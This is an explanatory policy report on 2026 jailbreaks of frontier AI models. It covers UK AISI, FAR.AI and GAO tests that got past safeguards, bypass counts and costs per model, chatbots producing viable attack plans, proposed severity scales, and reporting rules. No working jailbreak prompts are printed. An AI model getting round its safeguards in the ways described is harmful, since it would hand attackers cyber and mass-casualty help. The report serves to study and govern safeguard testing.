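On June 9, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, Davies announced on X that his team had already bypassed some of its safeguards. Within a few hours of getting access, the team had obtained malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of testing, the bypass sometimes also worked when the model used software tools to carry out several steps of a malicious task. Davies described this as "substantial progress" toward a universal bypass, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

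Anthropic already knew about the finding. According to CNAS, the company described it in the model card, the document about testing that accompanies a release. It is unclear whether Anthropic changed the safeguards in response before launch. No US official is known to have asked for a change or a delay because of the British result.

Early news coverage confused the two bypasses. SiliconANGLE suggested that the order stemmed from the British finding, and presented Anthropic's description of a "minor" risk as a reply to UK AISI. In its later account of the order, Anthropic discusses only Amazon's report.

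The British bypass sounds at least as serious as Amazon's, which yielded several software flaws and one demonstration of an exploit. But Davies gave no success rate and didn't describe the answers, so outsiders can't tell whether a weaker model would have given the same help.

### UK AISI's universal bypass of GPT-5.5

The April finding about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was broader. OpenAI gave UK AISI a set of malicious cybersecurity requests, and in six hours the institute's experts developed a bypass that worked on all of them, including in long tasks where the model acted on its own (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarizes the results). OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder.

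GPT-5.5 stayed on the market, and no government is known to have asked OpenAI to restrict it. In the same round of tests, it roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, at simulated cyberattacks. UK AISI cautioned that these tests measured capability under controlled conditions, against networks with no active defenders, and didn't necessarily show what an ordinary user could get from the model.

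### The bypasses of GPT-5.6 Sol

UK AISI later tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next flagship, in several rounds. Between rounds, it reported its findings and OpenAI strengthened the system. The testers found universal bypasses for cybersecurity requests in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and they didn't appear to make the model worse at hacking. This is OpenAI's summary of UK AISI's test, from the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), but a developer has little reason to exaggerate weaknesses in its own safeguards.

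The testers had information that a criminal would not have. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, gave them the exact wording of its policy, and showed them immediately how its classifiers had labelled each attempt. Someone without this information would probably need much longer.

By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific bypasses UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI's own automated search shows how a developer can block a known bypass quite thoroughly and still have little assurance about the next one. The company used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to look for universal bypasses and tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards on, an attacker using it could complete 10% of the tasks. That fell to zero after OpenAI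 added more protection.

In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited a universal bypass that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They described it as the most recent example of its kind, and were probably referring to UK AISI's work.

The US government controlled access to GPT-5.6 during this time and cleared it for general release on July 8, within a month of its order against another company's model, Fable 5. The British government had defeated GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing, and OpenAI published those results in the system card on July 9. It isn't known whether American officials had seen the results before approving the release. They took no known action after the results were published.

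### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July the non-profit FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies with the same set of attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, started from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand. The attacks were meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team dropped attacks that failed in small trials.

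An attack counted as a universal bypass of a model if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area. CNAS uses "universal" more broadly.

| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random attacks | Universal bypasses among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
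| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one area. The dollar figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking the models than for estimating what a criminal would spend. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every area. That overstates the result, because the technical report counts a bypass even if it works in only one area, and the expert's attacks produced no universal bypass of Grok 4.5 for biology.

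Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are less secure than a reader might infer from the zeros. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are more expensive but work better against strong safeguards. They also found no universal bypass of GPT-5.5, whose safeguards UK AISI had defeated in six hours, though OpenAI had since updated them. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence that Grok and Gemini had weak safeguards than that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had strong ones.

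The team didn't check whether the answers were correct or would have given an attacker any real advantage. It checked its automated grader against 600 human-labelled responses. The grader counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed nearly a quarter of the real successes, so the true number of bypasses may be higher.

Before publication, FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Governments could also ask for it. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in the week of July 13 and announced the results on July 29, so SpaceXAI had just over two weeks at most to act before the announcement. Timm and colleagues mention no reply from Google or SpaceXAI, and there is no sign that any government asked either company to withdraw its model.

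### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

The US government also found bypasses itself. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested the four most-used chatbots (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat. Investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing or an attack on the electrical grid (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

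All four chatbots produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Each platform's safeguards reacted, for instance by refusing a request, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, and judged all four viable. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new but was concerned that the chatbots had assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months.

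Four tests are too few to rank the companies. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO ran the experiment only once on each platform and didn't disclose which platform produced which plan. The tests do show that investigators with ordinary access could get past all four companies' safeguards.

GAO finished its report on October 16 and released it on November 18, at least four and a half months after the tests, and no withdrawal followed. Between the tests and the release, GAO interviewed officials from all four companies and gave them its findings when they asked. It also printed their comments. The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Hassan, who is due to chair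 the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, promised that one of the committee's first hearings would cover AI risks.

The lack of a withdrawal is not very surprising. GAO advises Congress and can't restrict a product. By November the companies were selling newer models, and the published results were anonymous, so an official who read them wouldn't have known which company to contact about which plan.

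### Why only Amazon's report led to a withdrawal

The breadth of the bypass is a poor explanation for why Amazon's finding led to a withdrawal and these did not. UK AISI bypassed the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol across a whole class of cybersecurity requests, and nobody has shown publicly that Amazon's technique works that broadly on Fable 5. FAR.AI and GAO obtained help with attacks meant to kill large numbers of people. Amazon's finding would rank near the bottom of this group by what the testers demonstrated.

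However, officials had to act on what they believed on June 12, which was that the bypass gave access to Mythos's hacking abilities. If they misjudged its severity, that mistake could have been decisive. The other cases don't rule this out, because it isn't known whether the same officials ever assessed those findings.

One official argued that other companies' models fell short of Mythos. That could justify treating Grok and Gemini differently, but it is less convincing for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5 had matched an earlier Mythos model, and GPT-5.6 Sol was stronger still. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at one of UK AISI's simulations, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2. However, OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol below the highest risk level in its own framework, and UK AISI's simulated networks were simpler than real ones.

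The two bypasses of Fable 5 are the most useful comparison because they involved the same model and developer, and the administration already distrusted Anthropic. UK AISI's finding became public on Tuesday without any visible reaction in Washington, while Amazon's led to an order by Friday. Since UK AISI's finding didn't lead to an order, neither the model's abilities nor Anthropic's bad relations with the government can have been enough to trigger one.

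Part of what changed between Tuesday and Friday was who raised the issue and how. Davies posted on X and Anthropic put the result in a long technical document, while Andy Jassy spoke directly to the treasury secretary. UK AISI has at least as good a claim to expertise in safeguards as Amazon, but it belongs to a foreign government, while CNAS notes that the administration called its own source a "highly credible trusted partner". Timing may also have mattered, because a weakness the developer publishes at launch looks like a result of normal testing, while a warning from someone else two days later can suggest that the developer missed it.

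The evidence isn't enough to separate the effects of the reporter, the route and the timing, because all three changed at once. Other companies were also reportedly calling officials that week. The British finding may even have contributed to the order by making Jassy's warning easier to believe.

Another plausible explanation is how each developer responded. OpenAI changed its safeguards after UK AISI's reports and accepted a limited release of GPT-5.6, while Anthropic resisted withdrawing Fable 5. But officials may also have been more patient with OpenAI because it had no history like Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

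These bypass cases do not separate the effect of cooperation from that of favour, because none involves a distrusted company that complied at once or a trusted one that refused. The closest example is the dispute over SK Telecom, in which Anthropic complied quickly and no export-control order followed. This somewhat supports the view that compliance mattered, although the dispute concerned a customer rather than a bypass.

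The order of events also limits what the later cases can prove. UK AISI bypassed GPT-5.5 before the June executive order on AI. The results from FAR.AI and GAO came out after the government had dealt with the complaints about its first withdrawal. Officials may have wanted to avoid more complaints, in which case their inaction is weak evidence of how they would have treated the same findings in early June.

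It is unclear whether anyone at the White House or the Commerce Department had read UK AISI's finding before Jassy called. If officials had read it and still let the launch go ahead, Amazon's standing or the way Jassy described the danger probably explains why they acted after his call. If they had not read it, they may have taken no action on the finding only because nobody brought it to them.

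## Scales for scoring the severity of a bypass

When officials and Anthropic argued in June 2026 about the severity of the Fable 5 bypass, they had no agreed way to measure it. Within five months, CNAS, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum had proposed ways to grade bypasses.

People will probably never stop finding bypasses. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Developers will therefore keep needing a severity scale to decide which bypasses to fix first, and officials will need one to decide which to treat as emergencies.

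### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic outlined its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale on June 30, when it announced the return of Fable 5, and published a fuller draft in July. The scale covers only bypasses of cybersecurity safeguards. A scorer rates each bypass on four axes, which Anthropic defines roughly as follows.

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
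| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available | Nothing beyond those tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
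| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain runs from 0 to 4. Breadth and discoverability also start at zero, for the cases at the low end of the table.

Capability gain depends on how much the answers help someone who already knows about hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker must be at prompting AI models. A bypass would score high on capability gain and low on ease if only a very patient prompter could use it but it produced code that most professionals couldn't write. Unreliable output lowers capability gain. If a model suggests twenty flaws and only an expert can tell which two are real, the attacker still needs an expert's judgment.

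The sum of the four scores determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, an old method of attacking databases, is CJS-0 because common tutorials already contain it.

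Two rules modify the sum. Under the first, a bypass with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Without this rule, a well-known trick for getting textbook material out of a model would score points for being well known. But the rule makes the difference between zero and the lowest positive score matter a lot, since a bypass just above zero can still score points on the other three axes. The rule isn't in the June outline, where Anthropic said only that a bypass offering no more than existing tools would get a "low" score for capability gain.

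The other rule makes the computed level a floor, which a scorer may raise but not lower. Anthropic suggests three reasons for raising it: the bypass may have produced something dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer may have no way to block the bypass soon; or the bypass may combine with other open ones to create a greater risk. The rule doesn't prevent a developer from giving a low score on an axis in the first place, which would be an easier way to get a low level than lowering a high one afterward.

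Anthropic plans to use the scale to set its response. For the most severe class, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, and it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The June outline gives no deadlines for less severe bypasses. Anthropic separately promises to notify officials of "significant" bypasses, but that promise doesn't specify a CJS level, although a level would be the obvious way to define the word.

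### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show that a severity score depends on when someone assigns it. Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool that many Java programs use. NIST gave it 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws (Beraud, 2024). In Anthropic's example, someone bypasses a model's safeguards and gets the model to find Log4Shell at different times.

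Two versions of the example are set in December 2021, when researchers discovered the Log4Shell flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then. An attacker who got it from an AI model would have had a way into a huge number of systems that nobody yet knew to protect, so the capability gain is large. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth. But Anthropic counts an unknown critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the severity level, so the final level could still be high.

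The remaining version is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is zero, so the bypass is rated CJS-0. The model behaves as it does in the 2021 versions, and only the other available tools have changed.

CVSS base metrics, by contrast, describe characteristics of a flaw that are "constant over time and across user environments", according to *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification from FIRST, which maintains CVSS. Log4Shell's base severity therefore doesn't fall as scanners improve. The two scores are compatible because CVSS rates the flaw, while CJS rates how much the model helped to find it. An unpatched server is as vulnerable as it was in 2021, but an attacker no longer needs an AI model to find the weakness. Still, readers could easily misunderstand "CJS-0" next to the name Log4Shell.

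### Scoring Amazon's finding

Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published a CJS level for Amazon's finding. The two scorings below are unofficial and use words instead of points, because the public evidence doesn't support anything more exact.

| Axis | If Anthropic's account is right | If the administration's account is right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models gave the same answers | The maximum of 4, because the bypass opened up Mythos's hacking abilities |
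| Breadth | Not counted | High, if it opened up most of those abilities |
| Ease of weaponization | Not counted | Unclear |
| Discoverability | Not counted | Anywhere from zero to the maximum |
| Result | CJS-0 | Far above CJS-0, and possibly CJS-4 |

On Anthropic's account, capability gain is zero, so the scoring ends almost immediately. Under the June wording, capability gain would have been low, and the other axes might have counted. Breadth would have been above zero because the technique worked on several flaws. Ease of weaponization would probably have been fairly low because Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps to turn the answers into test scripts.

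The administration said people could use Fable 5 to reach Mythos's stronger abilities. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If a bypass gave the public that kind of help, it would be hard to justify less than the maximum score for capability gain. The score for breadth is less certain, because officials spoke of disabling only some of the guardrails.

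On either account, the bypass fits both the lowest and the highest scores for discoverability. Amazon was a trusted finder that kept the technique confidential, which earns a zero. But its researchers found the technique within about two days of the model's release, and Anthropic called it fairly simple. That suggests the bypass was so easy to find that it might as well have been public, which earns the maximum.

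This could change the level somewhat, but the main disagreement is about capability gain, which determines whether the other axes count at all. Agreeing on the scale would not have resolved it, because Anthropic was judging the answers in Amazon's report, while officials worried about what else the technique might make possible.

The CJS draft partly supports both approaches. In the Log4Shell example, the capability gain depends on which flaw the model found, which supports Anthropic's approach. But elsewhere in the same post, Anthropic says it would not want attackers to have a bypass that let Fable reliably find types of vulnerabilities no other model can. A scorer can judge whether a bypass does this only by looking beyond the answers in a report to what the technique can do.

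The choice also affects people who test responsibly, as Amazon's researchers did by using public and planted flaws. Finding a well-known flaw such as Log4Shell gives an attacker almost nothing new today, so a careful tester will tend to get CJS-0 even for a powerful technique. The same technique might score higher in a more dangerous test. The developer could correct for this by also trying the technique on hard tasks and scoring the best result.

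### CNAS's four axes

CNAS proposed its axes on June 26, four days before Anthropic's outline. Universality is the range of requests a bypass works on, from a single prompt to many prompts in several fields. CJS's breadth is similar but stays within cybersecurity. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the answers are, ranging from already available material to help with severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach. It is close to capability gain. Diffusion is the number of people who can obtain or reproduce the bypass. It is lowest when only one sophisticated team can do so and highest when somebody has published the prompt.

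Depth has no close counterpart in CJS. A shallow bypass works for one answer, a deeper one works throughout a conversation, and the deepest works on long tasks in which the model acts on its own. UK AISI's bypass of Fable 5 became deeper over two days of testing. A CJS scorer might record that change as greater ease of weaponization, since the model was doing more of the work, but could also miss it.

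CNAS's axes apply to every kind of dangerous help, so they could be used to rate the bombing and power-grid plans that GAO's investigators got from chatbots in 2026. A scale for hacking would mostly not cover those plans.

CNAS doesn't assign points, so it avoids a weakness of CJS, in which a widely known bypass of modest value could get the same total as a secret one that helps experts build serious attacks. Anthropic's discretion to raise a level partly corrects for this. With CNAS, though, two officials who agreed on all four axes could still disagree about the overall risk. They would also have had the same argument about Amazon's finding, under CNAS's "unlocks" heading.

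CNAS is more helpful on who should grade bypasses. It wants CAISI and the NSA to receive reports of new bypasses, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test it against models across the industry before assessing the risk. Testing variants of Amazon's technique would have addressed the officials' fear about what else it could do, and trying it on other models would have checked Anthropic's claim that those models could do the same. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

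The government would then match its response to the risk. The options for the model itself range from patching the one bypass, through correcting the safeguards more generally and limiting access to people with verified identities, to cutting off public access. Officials could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which might be the better response if attackers already had the bypass. CNAS doesn't specify how severe a bypass must be to justify each step, so officials would still have a lot of discretion.

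### The Frontier Model Forum's scale

The Frontier Model Forum proposed its scale in November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades bypasses by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These measures closely resemble three of the CJS axes, and Anthropic is a Forum member, so the Forum probably built on Anthropic's draft. It is unclear whether the Forum kept discoverability or changed how the scores combine, which companies have endorsed the scale, and whether a high rating brings a deadline for a fix or a duty to notify a government.

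The Forum is better suited than a single company to host a common scale, because its members include OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic didn't name among its drafting partners. A common scale could also make the Forum's private channel more useful, because a member that received a report marked "critical" would know to read it that day. However, a bypass may also work on models from developers outside the Forum.

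### Who decides the score

Anthropic and the Forum's members are writing rules for grading the failures of their own products. Resilient Cyber compares them to software vendors that maintain their own severity scales, and expects the same doubts about credibility. Those doubts are reasonable, given the disputes over severity that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe.

Software severity scores have a partial check. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for JPCERT/CC as of 08/07/2025* (2025) compares CVSS values from JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre, with NIST's own values for the same flaws. It covers eight metrics, such as whether an attacker needs a password. JPCERT/CC's overall result was 90.7%, in the middle of three tiers. NIST isn't necessarily right where the two differ, but anyone can see how closely they agree. No similar comparison appears to exist for bypasses. It would be harder to make,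 because the second scorer would need the prompts, the answers and access to the model, which the developer or finder may not want to share.

A public scale still helps researchers who find a bypass. They can work out its level before sending a report, and if they and the developer disagree, they can press the developer to explain which axis they scored incorrectly. This is more useful than arguing about whether the bypass is "minor". But the CJS draft describes no appeals procedure and names no outside body to settle disputes, so in practice the developer's score stands.

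Under CNAS's plan, CAISI and the NSA would settle disputes. The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would also grade bypasses independently. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might take on the work, but that would only replace one company's judgment with an industry group's.

Resilient Cyber would prefer to merge the effort with the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a project of the security non-profit OWASP that had reached version 0.8. AIVSS covers many weaknesses besides bypasses, such as tampering with training data. Its founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, CISA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The article's author is also one, so the recommendation isn't neutral. The concern about competing scales is still sound, because security teams wasted effort translating between incompatible scales before CVSS, and AI now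 has at least four candidates.

### When other models catch up

A bypass can become less severe without anyone fixing it, because capability gain depends on what else is available. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, Anthropic, September 2026) describes a new model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI that can build complete exploits by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so people can download it and run it themselves.

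The baseline now arguably includes anything GLM-5.3 can do. If a bypass got Fable to write an exploit that GLM-5.3 could also write, the capability gain from the bypass would be zero. A bypass rated CJS-4 in the spring could therefore be CJS-0 by the autumn, because another company had released a capable model with weak safeguards.

Anthropic already answers this in its Log4Shell example, where it says the level should fall when the baseline rises. This is mostly right. An attacker who has GLM-5.3 doesn't need to trick Claude, and blocking the same help in Claude would mainly inconvenience defenders. But two models that can both complete a task may differ greatly in how reliably, quickly or cheaply they do it. A weaker model that succeeds once in fifty attempts can do the task, but it gives an attacker less help than a model that succeeds reliably.

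The comparison can also become circular. Suppose the same bypass makes Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini write the same exploit. Each developer could point to the other two models and claim that the capability gain was zero, even though nobody could have got the exploit without the bypass. This could realistically happen, since the two bypasses that CERT/CC publicized in 2025 each worked on most of the popular chatbots. Scorers could avoid the problem by comparing the bypassed model with other models whose safeguards are working. Anthropic includes "comparable publicly deployed resources" in its baseline, but that phrase doesn't settle whether bypassed models count.

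The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), an earlier Frontier Model Forum report on the risk limits developers set for their models, discusses a related difficulty. It calls the choice of a baseline "an open question" and suggests that common industry practices might help.

Discoverability, by contrast, tends to rise over time. In February 2026 UK AISI developed an automated way of finding bypasses that needs only a model's responses. CNAS says the method started a new era of easier discovery. As such methods spread, a bypass that once took a specialist months to find could take much less time, which would raise its score if the capability gain was still above zero. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and a developer that leaves a minor bypass open should rescore it periodically.

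### What the CJS score leaves out

Two decades of experience with CVSS suggest that severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. A Resilient Cyber article criticizes base scores for measuring severity "in a vacuum", without considering whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. It cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. For years, US federal agencies based their deadlines for fixing flaws largely on these scores. CISA has since replaced that approach with a decision method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization.

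CJS has a similar gap, because none of its axes measures whether attackers are already using a bypass. Yet Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a bypass that somebody is using to devastate power grids or banks. A scorer could raise the level for that reason, but only by discretion, even though active use is perhaps the most urgent fact about a bypass. Software security has a separate tool for this, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which uses data about real attacks to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Comparable data on bypasses would have to come largely from developers' own monitoring.

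The score also doesn't account for where the model is used. Resilient Cyber points out that the same bypass would be far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. CVSS handles this with a separate set of environmental metrics that organizations can fill in themselves. CJS could add something similar, but Resilient Cyber expects that most organizations wouldn't fill it in, because most didn't with CVSS.

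These gaps matter less if people use CJS only to describe a bypass, but Anthropic also wants to use it to decide how to respond.

### Whether a score would restrain a government

Anthropic proposed the scale partly because, as it said on June 30, governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". A scale alone would probably not have prevented the June 12 order. Anthropic told officials that the bypass was minor, and they didn't believe it. A CJS-0 rating from the company would have been the same opinion, stated more formally.

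The rules also constrain a sceptical developer more than an alarmed official. Anyone applying the scale may raise the computed level if they think the four axes understate the danger, but nobody may lower it. Anthropic's list of reasons for raising the level is deliberately open-ended. In June, officials could have raised the level because Anthropic had no immediate fix.

A scale could even make drastic action more likely. If CJS-4 became a recognized category, a government might attach an automatic penalty to it, just as federal agencies attached deadlines to CVSS scores. That would make the government more predictable, which Anthropic wants. It would also give every developer a strong reason to keep its own bypasses from being scored above CJS-3.

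The scale would be most useful for getting people to state their evidence. An official who claimed that Fable 5 gave users Mythos-level help would have to show expert-level output to justify the maximum score for capability gain. Anthropic would have to show that weaker models could match the technique's output on hard tasks as well as easy ones. CAISI could have checked both claims. Howard Lutnick would have found a CJS-0 rating from CAISI much harder to dismiss than one from Anthropic, because CAISI is part of his department.

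## What laws and government programmes do with a reported bypass

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the United States or Europe clearly requires a developer to report a bypass that hasn't yet hurt anyone. California, New York and the European Union focus their reporting duties on serious incidents, such as deaths or damage to infrastructure. The US government has two relevant voluntary programmes. One deals with software flaws, and the government has kept the terms of the other secret.

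| Regime | Is a bypass without harm reportable? | Who reports, and how fast | To whom | Can a competitor report? | What the authority may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clearinghouse (GOLD EAGLE) | No, it handles software flaws | Anyone willing, with no deadline | A clearinghouse led by the Treasury | Nothing excludes it | Check flaws and coordinate patches |
| US voluntary framework | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, apart from early testing and a say in who gets early access |
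| California's SB 53 | No | The developer, within 15 days of discovering an incident, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services | Probably, as a member of the public | Pass the report on, and seek a fine if the developer broke the law |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Probably not | The developer, within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably, as a member of the public | Much the same as in California |
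| EU AI Act | Not as a serious incident | The developer, "without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office | Yes, if it builds products on the model | Test the model, demand changes, restrict or recall it, and impose fines |

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, ten days before the government restricted Fable 5. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that chose to take part. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the clearinghouse coordinate the search for "software vulnerabilities", check the findings and organize the patches, but doesn't mention bypasses.

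If Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to discover an unknown flaw in a popular program, the clearinghouse could have taken their report and arranged a patch, but it had no instructions about the bypass that let them find the flaw.

The clearinghouse opened on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE, and the White House (2026) said it was already receiving and prioritizing flaws. The Treasury manages it with help from CISA, the Defense Department and private companies, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Officials also planned to use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws.

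GOLD EAGLE sorts the reports that AI tools generate and sends some of them to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC has used to coordinate disclosure since 2020 (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). CERT/CC has already handled two bypasses that affected most popular chatbots, so the same route could carry bypass reports if officials chose to accept them. Finders can also report directly to VINCE, in some cases anonymously, and a competitor could do the same.

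Anyone who reports this way has uncertain legal protection. The K&L Gates lawyers point out that the main protection for companies, the 2015 cyber-threat sharing law, was due to expire on September 30 and might not cover reports sent through a university-run platform. Individual researchers depend on a Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but companies can still sue them, and any administration can change the policy. Two weeks after the launch, the government had not explained how companies could take part or how it would keep their submissions confidential.

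### The secret framework

Section 3 of the order covers models before release. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not cover testing safeguards or what should happen when somebody bypasses them after release. Under the order, nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

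*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities by its deadline at the start of August. The administration did not publish the framework, and only participating companies can see the details, so outside researchers cannot find out whether it covers bypasses. The participants include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

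Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law on public access to government records, and sued on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects that officials are choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which products companies can release. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

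The government refused to release the records in a letter of October 30, which came with an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the list, which comes to 60 pages. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest is from June 25, about five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing partners before they had agreed the rules for it.

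Protect Democracy had also asked for records showing the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse. The government identified only one document, a May draft of an executive order on AI security, and withheld that too. The index lists no document describing the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE.

Officials cited national security, the 2015 cyber-threat law, confidential business information and privileged advice as reasons for secrecy. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because the lists of partners come from companies' confidential customer lists, and details of the classified tests could help a developer train a model to pass them. The case for keeping the whole framework secret seems weaker, since an attacker would learn very little from a page listing who should report a dangerous bypass and to which office.

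### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

Before the framework existed, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 to organizations that officials had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this limit to pressure from the administration.

Companies had previously chosen their own early users, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak, a similar cybersecurity programme. In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials were now dictating who got access to new frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, reprint). A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases.

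The two accounts are compatible if "approval" means formal permission to sell a product. But the withheld messages show that the government cleared individual partners for early access, and a company loses much of its control over a release when it can't choose its first customers.

Several critics concluded that the United States now effectively had a licensing system. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary order had created involuntary preapproval, and cited Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. In August, the Center for American Progress called the finished framework voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare, also described a de facto licensing system.

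The critics are right about June, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence and OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a developer that resisted. It is harder to judge how much pressure the government has applied since then, because the rules and the correspondence are secret. A developer may also cooperate because it wants the government's help with testing.

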